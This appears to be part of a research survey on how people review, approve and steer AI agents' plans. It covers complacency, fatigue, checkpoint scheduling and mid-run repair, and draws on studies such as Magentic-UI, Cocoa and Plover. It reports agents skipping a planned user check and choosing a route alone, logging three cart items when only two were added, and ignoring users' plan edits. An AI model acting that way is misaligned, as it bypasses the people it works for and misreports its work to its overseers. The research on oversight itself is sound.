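Users could instead decide when to call up a prompt. One interviewee who preferred to work without prompts thought the assumptions question might help in more uncertain situations. But users often feel sure when they shouldn't, as most of those who saw the faulty currency plan did, and then they would have no reason to call up a prompt.

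## Whether users keep checking after they approve a plan

A user can read a plan carefully, fix everything wrong with it and still end up with the wrong charger, because the agent can make mistakes when it carries out the steps. Plan review gives users lasting control only if they notice those mistakes, and approving a plan may make them feel that they can stop checking.

### Good plans that fail

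In the study of user trust by Gaole He and colleagues, about a third of the tasks with top-rated plans (235 of 717) still failed, for these reasons:

| Cause of failure | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Right kind of action, wrong detail | 48.9% | 115 |
| No valid action at some step | 48.5% | 114 |
| Wrong kind of action | 2.6% | 6 |

In the charger example, the agent might open the order form as planned but get a detail wrong by entering the wrong laptop model. A user could easily overlook this because the agent is taking the action they expected.

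Planning a trip to Japan accounted for most of the failures (by a rough calculation, about 200 of the 235 across all groups), so a third is not a general failure rate. Among people who couldn't edit their plans, the trip task failed about 108 times out of 127 (85%), while the alarm and flight tasks together failed about 17 times out of 254 (7%).

All three plans had the top rating, so a user could not have known from reading them that the trip needed much closer watching than the flights. A current agent would surely make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo did.

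Errors can also occur between the edit and the first action. Some of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study changed the plan, but the system did not use their changes. They could discover this only by looking at what the system did.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports task results from what appear to be the same 12 sessions, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of 12 aquarium calculations. In total, 16 of 31 results were wrong, although every participant could edit the plan beforehand and watch the browser afterwards.

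Some of the errors were plainly visible. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent didn't scroll to the appetiser section, even though its heading was on the screen. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two.

These results can't show whether plan review made people more watchful or less, because every participant had it. They were also running three tasks at once, so they would probably have missed some errors anyway.

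### How much less checking is reasonable

Users who have reviewed a plan have some reason to check its execution less closely. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks and writes faulty plans for 20 of them, all of which fail. It also makes a mistake in carrying out one in ten sound plans, and those tasks fail too. Without review, 28 tasks fail, 20 because of the plan and eight because of the execution. If users repair every faulty plan, all 100 plans are sound and only ten tasks fail.

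If *q* is the share of faulty plans and *e* is the share of sound plans that the agent executes badly, perfect review reduces the failure rate from *q* + (1 − *q*)*e* to *e*.

In this example, the total number of failures falls by almost two-thirds, but execution failures rise from eight to ten because the agent now has 20 more sound plans that it could carry out badly. So even after a perfect plan review, users can stop looking only for the mistakes they have already corrected, and they have no reason to check the execution less.

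Users who have reviewed a plan may still need less time to check the agent's work. Someone who has just changed "Amazon" to "Microsoft" in a plan can glance at the browser's address bar and know whether the agent went to the right shop, while someone who never saw the plan would first have to work out what the agent was trying to do. A short look may therefore catch more than a long one, so time spent watching the browser is a poor measure of vigilance.

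### Complacency, fatigue and good judgement

People may check an agent less because they are complacent, because they are tired, or because they have correctly judged that more checking isn't worth the effort. An observer who sees only that a user has stopped reading can't tell which reason applies.

| Reason | Why people check less | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The plan or the agent seems reliable | They miss costly errors that they could have seen, especially after a smooth start |
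| Fatigue | The work is long or repetitive | Checking declines over a session, with or without a plan, and recovers after a break |
| Good judgement | A check would cost more than the errors it prevents | They check less only where errors are rare, cheap or easy to undo |

The right response depends on why a user stops checking. A break helps a tired user but not a complacent one, and a user who has correctly judged that more checking is unnecessary needs no help.

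To test whether plan review causes complacency, researchers would have to randomly assign people to review a plan or to start the same run without one. They would then introduce errors after approval, so that even a perfect review could not have caught them. For example, the agent could go to Microsoft's shop as agreed but then put two chargers in the cart. The researchers would measure whether people stop the agent or report the mistake. Some runs should contain no error, because otherwise someone who stops every run would get a perfect detection score.

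A few additions to the study would separate the three explanations. If people who rest halfway through detect more errors afterwards, fatigue is part of the problem. If people told that errors are rare and harmless check less, while those told that errors are serious keep checking, they are judging how much checking is needed. A third group that reads the plan but cannot change or approve it would show whether any effect comes from knowing the plan or from approving it.

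The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose half the people without a plan notice a planted error, and plan review lowers this to 40%. With one error per person, researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting several errors per person would reduce the number needed, but participants would also learn to expect errors.

### The argument for complacency

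The concern comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies findings from that field to AI agents. It is a position paper based on earlier research, with no new experiment.

Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system does, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. Human-factors researchers call one form of this the out-of-the-loop problem. When people go from doing a task to receiving information about it, they lose situation awareness, which is their perception and understanding of what is going on. Yet they are still expected to recognise the rare moment when something is wrong and act on it.

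Applied to plan review, the argument runs roughly as follows. The user puts effort into the plan and gets a tidy list that seems to cover everything, so approving it feels like finishing the difficult part. The display then shows the agent moving through the same steps in the same order. This looks like confirmation, but "find the charger" can appear as complete whichever charger the agent found. The user turns to something else and, by the time the agent reaches the checkout, has only a vague idea of what it has done.

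There is also a good argument that plan review keeps users involved. In the classic cases, the operator watches a machine follow a course that somebody else set. A user who has edited a plan has done some of the thinking and knows what should happen, so departures from the plan may stand out. Both effects could also occur together, with users becoming quicker to notice a wrong shop but slower to notice a wrong connector, which the plan never mentioned.

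Plan review may avoid what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. A plan needs approval once, or a few times if it changes. But each approval covers many more actions, so a careless one does more damage.

Better agents make the problem harder in one respect, because their users get less practice at spotting failures and fewer reminders to look for them. A user whose agent fails in one run out of three gets both regularly. If the agent fails once in 200 runs, checking every run closely is probably a waste of time when it's only buying a charger, but the user may be badly out of practice when it handles something more important.

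### The trip to Japan

The trip-planning task in Gaole He and colleagues' study comes closest to testing the complacency argument. The request was for a week in Japan with seven stops, one on a fixed date, and hotels at most 10,000 yen a night. The plan was correct. The agent was to draw up several itineraries, show them to the user and ask the user to pick one.

In the sample run that the researchers published, the plan included a check by the user, but the agent skipped it and picked a route itself. It chose the first route, although only the second matched the request, and then booked hotels for the wrong route. Anyone who remembered the plan could have taken the missing check as a clue that something was wrong.

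Supervisors could replace this choice. Supervision raised the success rate from 6% to 23% with a fixed plan and from 3% to 22% with an editable one.

Supervisors who could edit the plan did almost exactly as well as those who couldn't, with about 13 successes among 60 people compared with 15 among 64. More than three-quarters of each group ended up with the wrong trip. When the researchers left out the plans that editing had made worse, the success rate was 23% in both groups. If working on the plan had made people careless about its execution, those who could edit it should have done worse, so these results show no sign that being able to edit a plan adds to complacency.

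Of the 124 people who supervised the agent, 114 tried to change at least one action during the six tasks rather than simply clicking "Proceed" throughout. Together, they specified an action by hand 445 times and gave the agent written feedback 254 times. At least part of the difficulty was knowing where to intervene. The agent's proposal to select "route-1" looked ordinary, and a supervisor had to compare the first route with a long request to see that it was wrong.

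The comparison is weak evidence. It rests on one task, and with groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect. Everyone also read the plan and said whether they trusted it, but only one group could edit it. Complacency that comes from reading a plausible plan would therefore affect both groups equally.

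Some trips failed for reasons other than the route. Trips account for some 200 of the 235 failures, but wrong details caused only about 115 of the 235. At least 80 or so trips must have failed in another way, nearly always because the agent produced no valid action at some step. Noticing that an agent is stuck takes less care than noticing a plausible but wrong choice, so the success rate mixes two rather different tests of attention.

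### Trust in trips that had gone wrong

The same study also measured more directly whether people noticed. After each task, participants said whether they trusted the execution to give a correct outcome. As with plans, they scored 1 for trusting a correct outcome or distrusting a wrong one.

Among supervisors with a fixed plan, between about half and four-fifths of those whose trip failed trusted it anyway. This range comes from the group's 23% success rate and average score of 0.38. If every successful supervisor trusted the outcome, they contributed 0.23 to the score, and the other 0.15 came from people who rightly distrusted a failed trip. Since 77% of the trips failed, that is about one-fifth of the people whose trip failed. If none of the successful supervisors trusted the outcome, the full 0.38 came from people who distrusted a failed trip, or about half of those whose trip failed.

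The table gives the same calculation for all four groups. It leaves out plans that editing had made worse, as the researchers did.

| Group | Success | Trust score | Failed trips that people trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed, agent alone | 6% | 0.37 | 61% to 67% |
| Plan editable, agent alone | 4% | 0.28 | 71% to 75% |
| Plan fixed, supervised | 23% | 0.38 | 51% to 81% |
| Plan editable, supervised | 23% | 0.42 | 45% to 75% |

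When the agent worked alone, people who could edit the plan were somewhat more likely to trust a failed trip, which fits the complacency argument. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and among supervisors the trust score differed in the opposite direction. Across all six tasks, the average score was between 0.64 and 0.66 in every group.

Leaving out the damaged plans may make the editors look slightly better than they were, because it removes some of the careless ones. Still, if being able to edit had a large effect on whether people recognised failures, it would probably have shown up in that average.

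People's confidence in the execution doesn't support the complacency argument either. The group that neither edited nor supervised was the most confident. If approving an edited plan made people feel safe, those who could edit should have been unusually confident instead. Supervision lowered people's confidence in the execution, just as editing lowered their confidence in the plan.

A different pattern in the data fits the human-factors account better. People with more experience of automatic assistants tended to be worse at telling correct outcomes from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.20), as did people who generally trust automation more (−0.17). Both correlations are small, and they involve experience and attitudes people had before the study, so they don't measure the effect of approving a plan.

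### Less checking as a session goes on

The AMBIPOM study has the clearest account of people checking less over time. Its sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, including demonstrations and questionnaires. Early on, participants often redid calculations by hand or read the results of individual steps. In the second half, Zeyu He and colleagues noticed participants hurrying towards the end and accepting plausible answers without rechecking the steps behind them.

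These expert users might have been expected to check more carefully, since they had rated their own habit of verifying language models' output at 5.3 out of 7 on average.

Zeyu He and colleagues describe participants checking less as the session went on and attribute this to fatigue. The timing supports them. The questions came in random order, so the later ones were probably no easier to check. If approving a plan were the cause, checking should have dropped within each question, once the participant was satisfied with the plan, and picked up again with the next one. However, the researchers report the decline from observation, without counts, and nobody did the same work without a plan for comparison.

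They also call the decline part of a "trust-fatigue paradox", in which trust rose while checking fell. The evidence for rising trust is poor. The average rating went from 3.62 to 5.54 out of 7, but the two figures come from different questions. The first was about whether information from language models is accurate in general, and the second was about whether the automatic merge and split buttons make appropriate changes. Someone can reasonably doubt a chatbot's facts and still trust it to split a step.

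This kind of fatigue matters more for people who oversee agents all day than for someone who orders a charger once a year. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations train overseers to recognise the signs of tiredness and rotate them before their attention fails. A person shopping at home has nobody to hand over to, so it would probably be more useful if the software highlighted the few results that most need checking, which Zeyu He and colleagues also recommend.

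### Leaving the agent to work alone

Many people don't intend to watch the agent work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that eight of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI sessions wanted to leave it running and come back later, largely because it was slow. One participant was uneasy about letting an unpredictable process act for them, but thought that watching it all the time "defeats the whole purpose".

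Three participants felt more comfortable leaving tasks in the background because of Magentic-UI's safeguards. One was confident about running several tasks while doing something else because there seemed to be so many safeguards. Such confidence could be a sign of complacency, but it may have been justified. The safeguards included action approval, so a user who looked away could still expect to be asked about a payment. The participants were describing how the whole system made them feel, so it's impossible to say how much of their comfort came from having reviewed the plan.

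Participants varied widely in how they checked. One went through the code and every screenshot, while another glanced at results as they appeared. Four checked mainly at the end, or expected that they usually would, and four looked more closely only when something seemed wrong. That last approach is efficient when errors are obvious, but it doesn't catch less visible ones, such as recipes missing from a neat list.

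Checking later can also be harder than checking along the way. Some participants easily caught up when they returned to a task because they could read the summaries. Others found the record of the agent's work long and repetitive, and one said it was difficult to go back after missing a point.

Two participants each noticed a problem and did nothing about it. The first saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. That is good judgement, at least if the user only needs something to cook. The second realised that the agent wasn't taking aquarium prices from the official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and concluded, "I'm just gonna trust it." That is closer to automation bias, because the participant had contrary evidence and set it aside. If an experiment recorded only whether people were looking at the screen,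 both participants would be classed as vigilant.

### When a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked another 12 people to judge whether Magentic-UI had answered a question correctly after it finished, using three different summaries of what it had done. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart, which focused most on the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

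This matters for plan review because a plan also describes a reasonable process. A user who remembers approving "find the price of an annual pass, then compare it with four visits" may accept the answer because the method was sound, even though the agent used the price for the wrong age group. The study didn't test this directly, because its participants judged finished tasks and hadn't approved a plan themselves. Hiding the process wouldn't solve the problem, because participants felt lost without it.

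For a third study, also with 12 people, the researchers built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, and the time saved was moderately large (Hedges' *g* = −0.65, measured in standard deviations). But their accuracy barely changed (0.18), and when they missed an error they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

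These effects are uncertain because so few people took part, but they suggest that an interface can make users feel they are checking more thoroughly when they aren't, which is the main concern about plan review.

### Developers who rely on the plan

Professional programmers have more practice with agents than any of these participants, and some check the plan so that they can check less later. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents such as Claude Code at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did.

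The developers rarely watched their agents work, and instead put their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards. Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning during a run, and those who did tended to skim it.

According to the researchers, five of the 17 developers took a shortcut in the reviews by treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. A plan is much easier to check than code, so these developers judged the work partly by the quality of the plan. One said they didn't care what the agent did in between and "just look at the plan". Another had found it too slow to watch and criticise every step, and had switched to writing detailed specifications that the agent could follow blindly.

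Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about such shortcuts. One researcher saw them as risky, and the other saw them as a way of coping. After returning to the interviews, they agreed to describe the shortcuts as imperfect but necessary for a good enough review.

The developers' decision not to watch closely is defensible. They divided their work into small pieces, partly to make each one easy to test, and the researchers think this is why they saw little need to watch. A mistake in a small piece of code is usually easy to fix if somebody finds it before release. Several developers also relied on tests, which provide evidence about the code that doesn't come from the plan. They also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

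The interviews can't establish whether this judgement was sound, because the researchers asked developers what they did but didn't measure how many errors they missed. A developer who has never noticed a departure from the plan may have an agent that follows it, or may not have checked. The sample was also small and drawn mostly from one company, and developers with larger tasks might watch more closely.

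The weak point is the assumption that the agent followed the plan. The agent wrote the plan before it started, so the plan can't show that the agent carried it out. In the trip to Japan, the agent planned to let the user choose the route, but a reviewer who reread the plan couldn't have told whether it did.

Reviewing at the end also suits code better than errands. A developer can reject a bad change before it reaches anyone else. If an agent has ordered the wrong charger, the user has to send it back, and if it has paid the wrong person, there may be no way to undo the payment. For tasks like these, users can't safely leave all their checking until the agent has finished.

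## Changing the plan while the agent works

Reviewing a plan only once, before the agent starts, works best when users already know what they want and can see what is wrong with the plan. They often learn these things only from the agent's early results. Someone who has approved a plan to buy a Surface charger from Microsoft may not realise that chargers differ in power until the agent opens the product page. They saw nothing to correct when they reviewed the plan because they didn't know there was a choice to make.

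Some of the agent's mistakes also stay hidden until it starts work. In the user study by Mozannar and colleagues, Magentic-UI looked up aquarium prices assuming that the participant didn't live in Washington State. A user couldn't see that assumption in a plan step such as "find the ticket prices".

Better preparation can help users discover some requirements earlier. In the spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues, users identified more than a third of their new requirements in response to the agent's questions, before it had changed anything. But an agent can ask only about choices it foresees, so several research teams have built systems that let users redirect the agent during the run.

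### A whole plan or one step at a time

An agent could avoid the problem by proposing one step at a time instead of asking for approval of a whole plan. It would carry out each step and use the result to propose the next. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with editing the whole plan in advance.

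In an initial study, 15 people analysed data with ChatGPT and a plugin that ran its code. Participants wrote 301 prompts, 36 of which corrected an assumption the AI had made. Wrong assumptions accumulated over long conversations, and participants wanted an undo button. One resorted to telling ChatGPT to "ignore the previous data cleansing steps and do it from scratch".

The researchers then built three tools on GPT-4 Turbo:

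- **Phasewise** covers the whole task in advance. It lists the relevant columns of data with its assumptions about each, then a plan, then the code. The user can edit each part before the tool writes the next.
- **Stepwise** has no overall plan. It proposes one subgoal with its assumptions, which the user can edit, then writes and runs the code and proposes the next subgoal.
- **Conversational**, the baseline, lists its assumptions and actions but doesn't let the user edit them. It immediately runs code for the entire task, and the user can respond only with another message.

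Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each tool. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI would fail without help, and it failed in all ten trial runs of every task on every tool. In one dataset, only the first tag in each list began with a capital letter, so a program could treat the same tag as two different ones.

Participants felt significantly more in control with Phasewise and Stepwise than with the baseline, and found it easier to step in, correct the AI and check its work. But there was no difference in how often they succeeded or how long they took.

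Each task had two planted problems, and the experimenter checked participants' answers and gave up to two hints, which may have hidden a difference in success. It is also hard to attribute the sense of control to any one feature. Unlike the baseline, both new tools let people edit the code and ask questions in a side panel, so participants might have felt more in control even without an editable plan or editable assumptions.

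The results don't indicate that approving a whole plan in advance led to worse work than going step by step. This may be because Phasewise users could examine the data before any code ran. They could open a column, see samples of its values, and notice the inconsistent capitals. A shopper has no such data to examine unless the agent searches the shops before it writes the plan.

### Planning and working by turns in Cocoa

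Cocoa, the document editor for scientists, combines the two approaches. The user starts with a complete plan but can run it one step at a time. After each step, a sidebar shows what the agent found, such as papers, authors or topics. The user can delete a paper that doesn't belong or search for one the agent missed, and the next step uses the corrected list. Users can also run the whole plan at once and pause it after any step. If they change an earlier step, the agent reruns the later ones.

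In the laboratory study that recorded people's plan edits, Feng and colleagues also compared Cocoa with an ordinary chat window. Each of the 16 researchers spent about 25 minutes with each system, working on two open questions from their own projects. Both systems used the same GPT-4o agent with the same tools for finding and reading papers. The experimenters randomly assigned the questions to the systems and varied the order.

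| Measure | Chat | Cocoa | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer, median out of 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.005 |
| Easy to use, median out of 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1.000 |
| Useful, median out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Time spent passively inspecting output | 54.1% | 33.6% | < 0.001 |
| Time spent correcting output or doing steps by hand | 3.1% | 15.2% | < 0.001 |
| Time spent planning | 17.4% | 21.5% | 0.33 |

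No participant rated the chat window as easier to steer than Cocoa. The differences in ease of use and usefulness were not significant.

In a 25-minute session, time spent on passive inspection fell from about 13.5 minutes to 8.4, while time spent correcting results and doing steps by hand rose from less than one minute to nearly four. Feng and colleagues see this as a shift from passive reading to active steering, which is plausible, since people deleting papers from a list are also reading it. But the study didn't measure whether participants noticed more of the agent's mistakes. They deleted about two of the 13 items produced by an average step, which could mean the rest were relevant or people let some poor ones through.

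Participants' comments better explain why they wanted to change plans during the run. One reran a search to cover the journals and conferences they preferred, which led to further changes in the plan. Another was looking for papers on practical interventions when the agent produced unexpected search terms. The participant welcomed these as a way to broaden the topic and kept most of them for the later steps, a decision they could not have made when reviewing the plan at the start.

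Running one step at a time also kept early mistakes from spreading. Two participants checked and pruned the agent's list of papers before letting it continue, and one of them pointed out that correcting the list later would mean paying to rerun the steps after it. Others preferred to run all the steps without pausing because the agent could start the next step while they read the previous result.

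The comparison's main weakness is that the chat window had no editable plan, so Cocoa's better rating for steering could come from editing the plan at the start, changing it later, correcting the results, or simply seeing the work divided into steps. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a baseline with an editable plan that users can't run step by step. If Cocoa did better than that baseline, the advantage would have to come from what users could do after the plan started running. The first author also ran the sessions, and participants may have guessed which system was the team's own and rated it generously.

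### A week with Cocoa

Seven of the 16 researchers then volunteered to use Cocoa for a week, so they were probably among the more enthusiastic. Feng and colleagues asked them to spend at least 90 minutes with it and interviewed them afterwards. The week-long study had no comparison system, so its results describe how people worked but don't show that Cocoa helped.

These users kept more steps for themselves than they had in the laboratory, and often took turns with the agent. One had the agent find the key literature, added insights from interviews they had conducted, and then had the agent suggest interventions based on both. The same person would have given the agent more steps if the project had been at an earlier stage. Users therefore also needed time to learn which work to delegate, and this depended on the project.

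Some participants kept good results while revising other steps. One was satisfied with the papers from the first step and reran only the second to get something different out of them. When an edit made later steps obsolete, Cocoa replaced them, but participants sometimes wanted the old steps back because their results were still useful. Kazemitabaar and colleagues avoid this problem by saving the original version in a separate tab when a user changes an earlier part of the analysis.

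A few participants didn't want a full plan for brainstorming because they couldn't say what should come next until they had seen the last result. Participants liked having the whole plan for literature reviews, which follow a more predictable course. This suggests that approving a full plan upfront suits predictable tasks better. A user who orders the same printer ink every month loses little by approving the entire plan at the start, but one who is choosing a first laptop may want to approve only the search.

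### When the agent should stop for a check

In Cocoa, users decide when to pause. *Interactive Speculative Planning* similarly treats users' interruptions as a normal part of planning, and these interruptions can speed up the agent by giving it accurate steps. But a user who is busy with something else may not check on the agent until the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a way to calculate when the agent should stop and ask.

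In an initial study, eight people used three commercial or open-source agents, including ChatGPT's agent. They usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. In three of the 40 runs, all in a cooking game, people saw that the result was wrong but never found the first mistake, because they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

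Checking more often shortens the search for a mistake and leaves less work to redo, but each check takes time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes *n* steps later. If the agent has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, the expected time for the rest of the task is:

T(i, n) = c + pⁿ × B(i + n) + Σ pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p) × [kd + f + (n − k + 1)r + B(i + k − 1)]

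The sum runs from k = 1 to n, where *k* is the position of the first mistake. The other symbols are:

- *c*, the time to confirm the result at a check
- *d*, the time to inspect one step when looking for a mistake
- *f*, the time to tell the agent how to fix it
- *r*, the time the agent takes to redo one step
- B(x), the shortest expected time to finish from step *x*

The first term is the time the check takes. The second covers the case in which all *n* steps are right, and the sum covers every place where the first mistake could be. A program works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the interval with the shortest expected time at each point. In the full version, each step can have its own reliability and timings.

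For example, suppose an agent makes its first mistake in step 2 of a 12-step image-editing task, where each check takes 10 seconds and redoing a step takes another 10. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent has to redo only four, which takes 40 seconds. The extra check takes 10 seconds and saves 70 seconds of rework. If the first five steps had been right, the extra check would have wasted 10 seconds.

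The best number of checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the program placed a check after almost every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only at the end when it got 99% right.

### What happened when 48 people used the checks

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game, with scripted mistakes based on those of real agents. Each participant did each kind of task once with the calculated checks and once with a single check at the end. When participants marked the first wrong step, the agent redid the work from there. Participants also did one run in which the agent made no mistake.

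The calculated checks reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.54%. The saving depended mostly on where the mistake was:

| First mistake | Change in total time with calculated checks |
|---|---|
| Early | about −29% |
| Middle | about −2% |
| Late | +4.5% |

When the mistake came late, the earlier checks found nothing and the agent had little work to redo anyway. The saving also varied by task, from 7% for image editing to 17% for shopping.

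Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the calculated checks, seven preferred one check at the end, and two had no preference. More than three-quarters disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. One participant who preferred the calculated checks compared the agent to a new employee, whose work they would check at intermediate stages until it had gone well several times.

These figures probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use. The time comparison seems to include only runs with a mistake, and in a run without one, the extra checks can only add time. If they add about 12 seconds to a run without a mistake, as the figure for late mistakes suggests, and save 36 on average in a run with one, they save time overall only if more than about one run in four contains a mistake. The real threshold may be higher, because the checks still make a late mistake a little easier to find, so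 they may add more than 12 seconds when there is no mistake.

Zhou and colleagues also assumed a weak agent. They set it to get between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, so that only about a third of full runs would succeed, in line with the older benchmarks they cite. With a current agent that rarely makes mistakes on such tasks, their method would place few or no checks before the end.

According to the paper, sessions lasted about 15 minutes, but six runs of around four minutes each would take about 25. The run times therefore probably include some time when the agent was running but participants weren't waiting for it. If so, participants may have judged the checks without experiencing the full delays that the checks avoided.

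The study also reports how long people took but not how many mistakes they missed, so it doesn't show that more frequent checks help people notice more of them. Because participants were only looking for scripted mistakes, they had no chance to change their minds about what they wanted.

The formula accounts only for time, which makes it unsuitable for some decisions. If the agent is reliable and a check takes 10 seconds, the formula might leave out the check before a payment, even though a wrong payment may be impossible to reverse. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

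Their results also give some support to reviewing the plan at the start. Early mistakes waste the most time, and Zhou and colleagues think these often come from poorly communicated goals. Correcting such a misunderstanding in the plan prevents the mistake, so the user doesn't have to wait for the agent to redo the work, as they would if they found it at the first check.

### Repairing a run that has gone wrong

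Once the agent has started, changing the plan raises the question of what to do with finished work. *Plover* describes a system for agents that operate ordinary computer programs, and its rule is that a revision can change only the steps still to come. If *C* is the list of completed steps and *U* the list of unfinished ones, the plan at time *t* is P = (C, U), and every revision must satisfy

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ

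The rule makes sense for errands because an agent that reran "order the charger" would buy a second one, whereas Cocoa can safely repeat a literature search. But keeping completed steps in the list doesn't undo them, so if the agent has already ordered the wrong charger, the user has to add a step to cancel the order.

Plover's users can write a correction, edit the remaining steps or draw on a screenshot to show the agent where to click. All six people who tried an early version found drawing more precise than words for indicating a location. Plover also checks for signs that the agent is stuck. If the agent repeats the same actions while the screen barely changes, Plover stops the step and proposes another approach.

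To find out how many failures such corrections could fix, the researchers chose 38 tasks in browsers and office software that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in earlier tests. Plover completed 12 without help. The first author then guided it through the other 26, of which it had partly completed 10 and failed 16.

| Software | Tasks | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
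| Spreadsheet | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Word processor | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Several programs | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **26** | **17** | **6** | **3** |

With guidance, 23 of the 26 tasks had a better outcome. Seventeen became full successes, including all ten that had been partly completed. Tasks needed 2.04 interventions on average, most of them small. A written correction, such as "use the supplier dropdown on the left, not the archived list", took less than 15 seconds, and a drawing took less than 30.

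The results show what an expert can repair. The first author knew the system thoroughly and knew that every one of these tasks had gone wrong before, so the results don't show whether an ordinary user would notice the problems. The times appear to cover making the correction but not watching the run and working out what had happened, which may be harder. The researchers call their result an upper limit and say they wanted to establish whether the failures could be repaired before testing typical users.

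Even as a test of what can be repaired, the study lacks a comparison, because nobody reran the 26 tasks without guidance. Agents can behave differently on each attempt, and 12 of the original 38 tasks had succeeded in Plover despite failing elsewhere. At the same rate, about eight of the 26 would have succeeded on another unaided attempt. The true number is probably lower, since these were the harder tasks, but some of the 17 successes may be due more to the second try than to the guidance.

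Plover usually recovered when the agent had clicked the wrong item or misread a dialogue box. It did worst when an error in the original plan had led to further errors, as happened in two of the three tasks that still failed despite attempts at repair. The researchers conclude that some problems need to be addressed during planning because later corrections can't fix them.

### A simulated user with the solution

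In another test of what a user's help can add, Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user. They ran Magentic-UI, with agents based on GPT-4o, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions each have a single correct answer but may require web searches, files or code.

Magentic-UI answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on its own. It answered 51.9% correctly with help from a simulated user that ran on the same model, GPT-4o, but had a human-written solution for each question. It answered 42.6% correctly when the simulated user had no solutions but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini.

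The simulated user could give feedback on the plan before the run, help when Magentic-UI got stuck and asked, and supply the final answer if Magentic-UI failed to give one. The results show only the combined effect of these three kinds of help.

The rise from 30.3% to 51.9% is about 35 more correct answers. The user with the solutions supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions, or about 29. Feedback on the plan and help during the run could therefore together account for anywhere from about six of the additional correct answers to all of them. The low figure assumes that all 29 supplied answers were right and that Magentic-UI would have got none of them right alone, while the high figure assumes that all 29 were wrong.

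Magentic-UI asked the simulated user for help on only 10% of the questions, or about 16. Much of the remaining improvement may have come from better plans, but a little help at the right moment could also have led to correct answers on some of those 16. The simulated user was told to guide Magentic-UI without revealing the answer, but it revealed the answer in about 6% of the tasks in which Magentic-UI gave the final answer itself.

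To separate these effects, the researchers would need to test each kind of help separately on the same questions. One simulated user would comment only on the plan, another would help only when asked, and neither would supply the final answer. The researchers would also need questions whose written solutions don't contain the answer, because comments on the plan could otherwise reveal it.

Mozannar and colleagues describe their results as a lower limit on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time without waiting to be asked. But real users rarely have a written solution, since they would then have little reason to ask an agent.

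Real users also can't be sure the agent will act on what they tell it. In the Magentic-UI user study, one participant added an option that had no effect, and said the agent "seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do".
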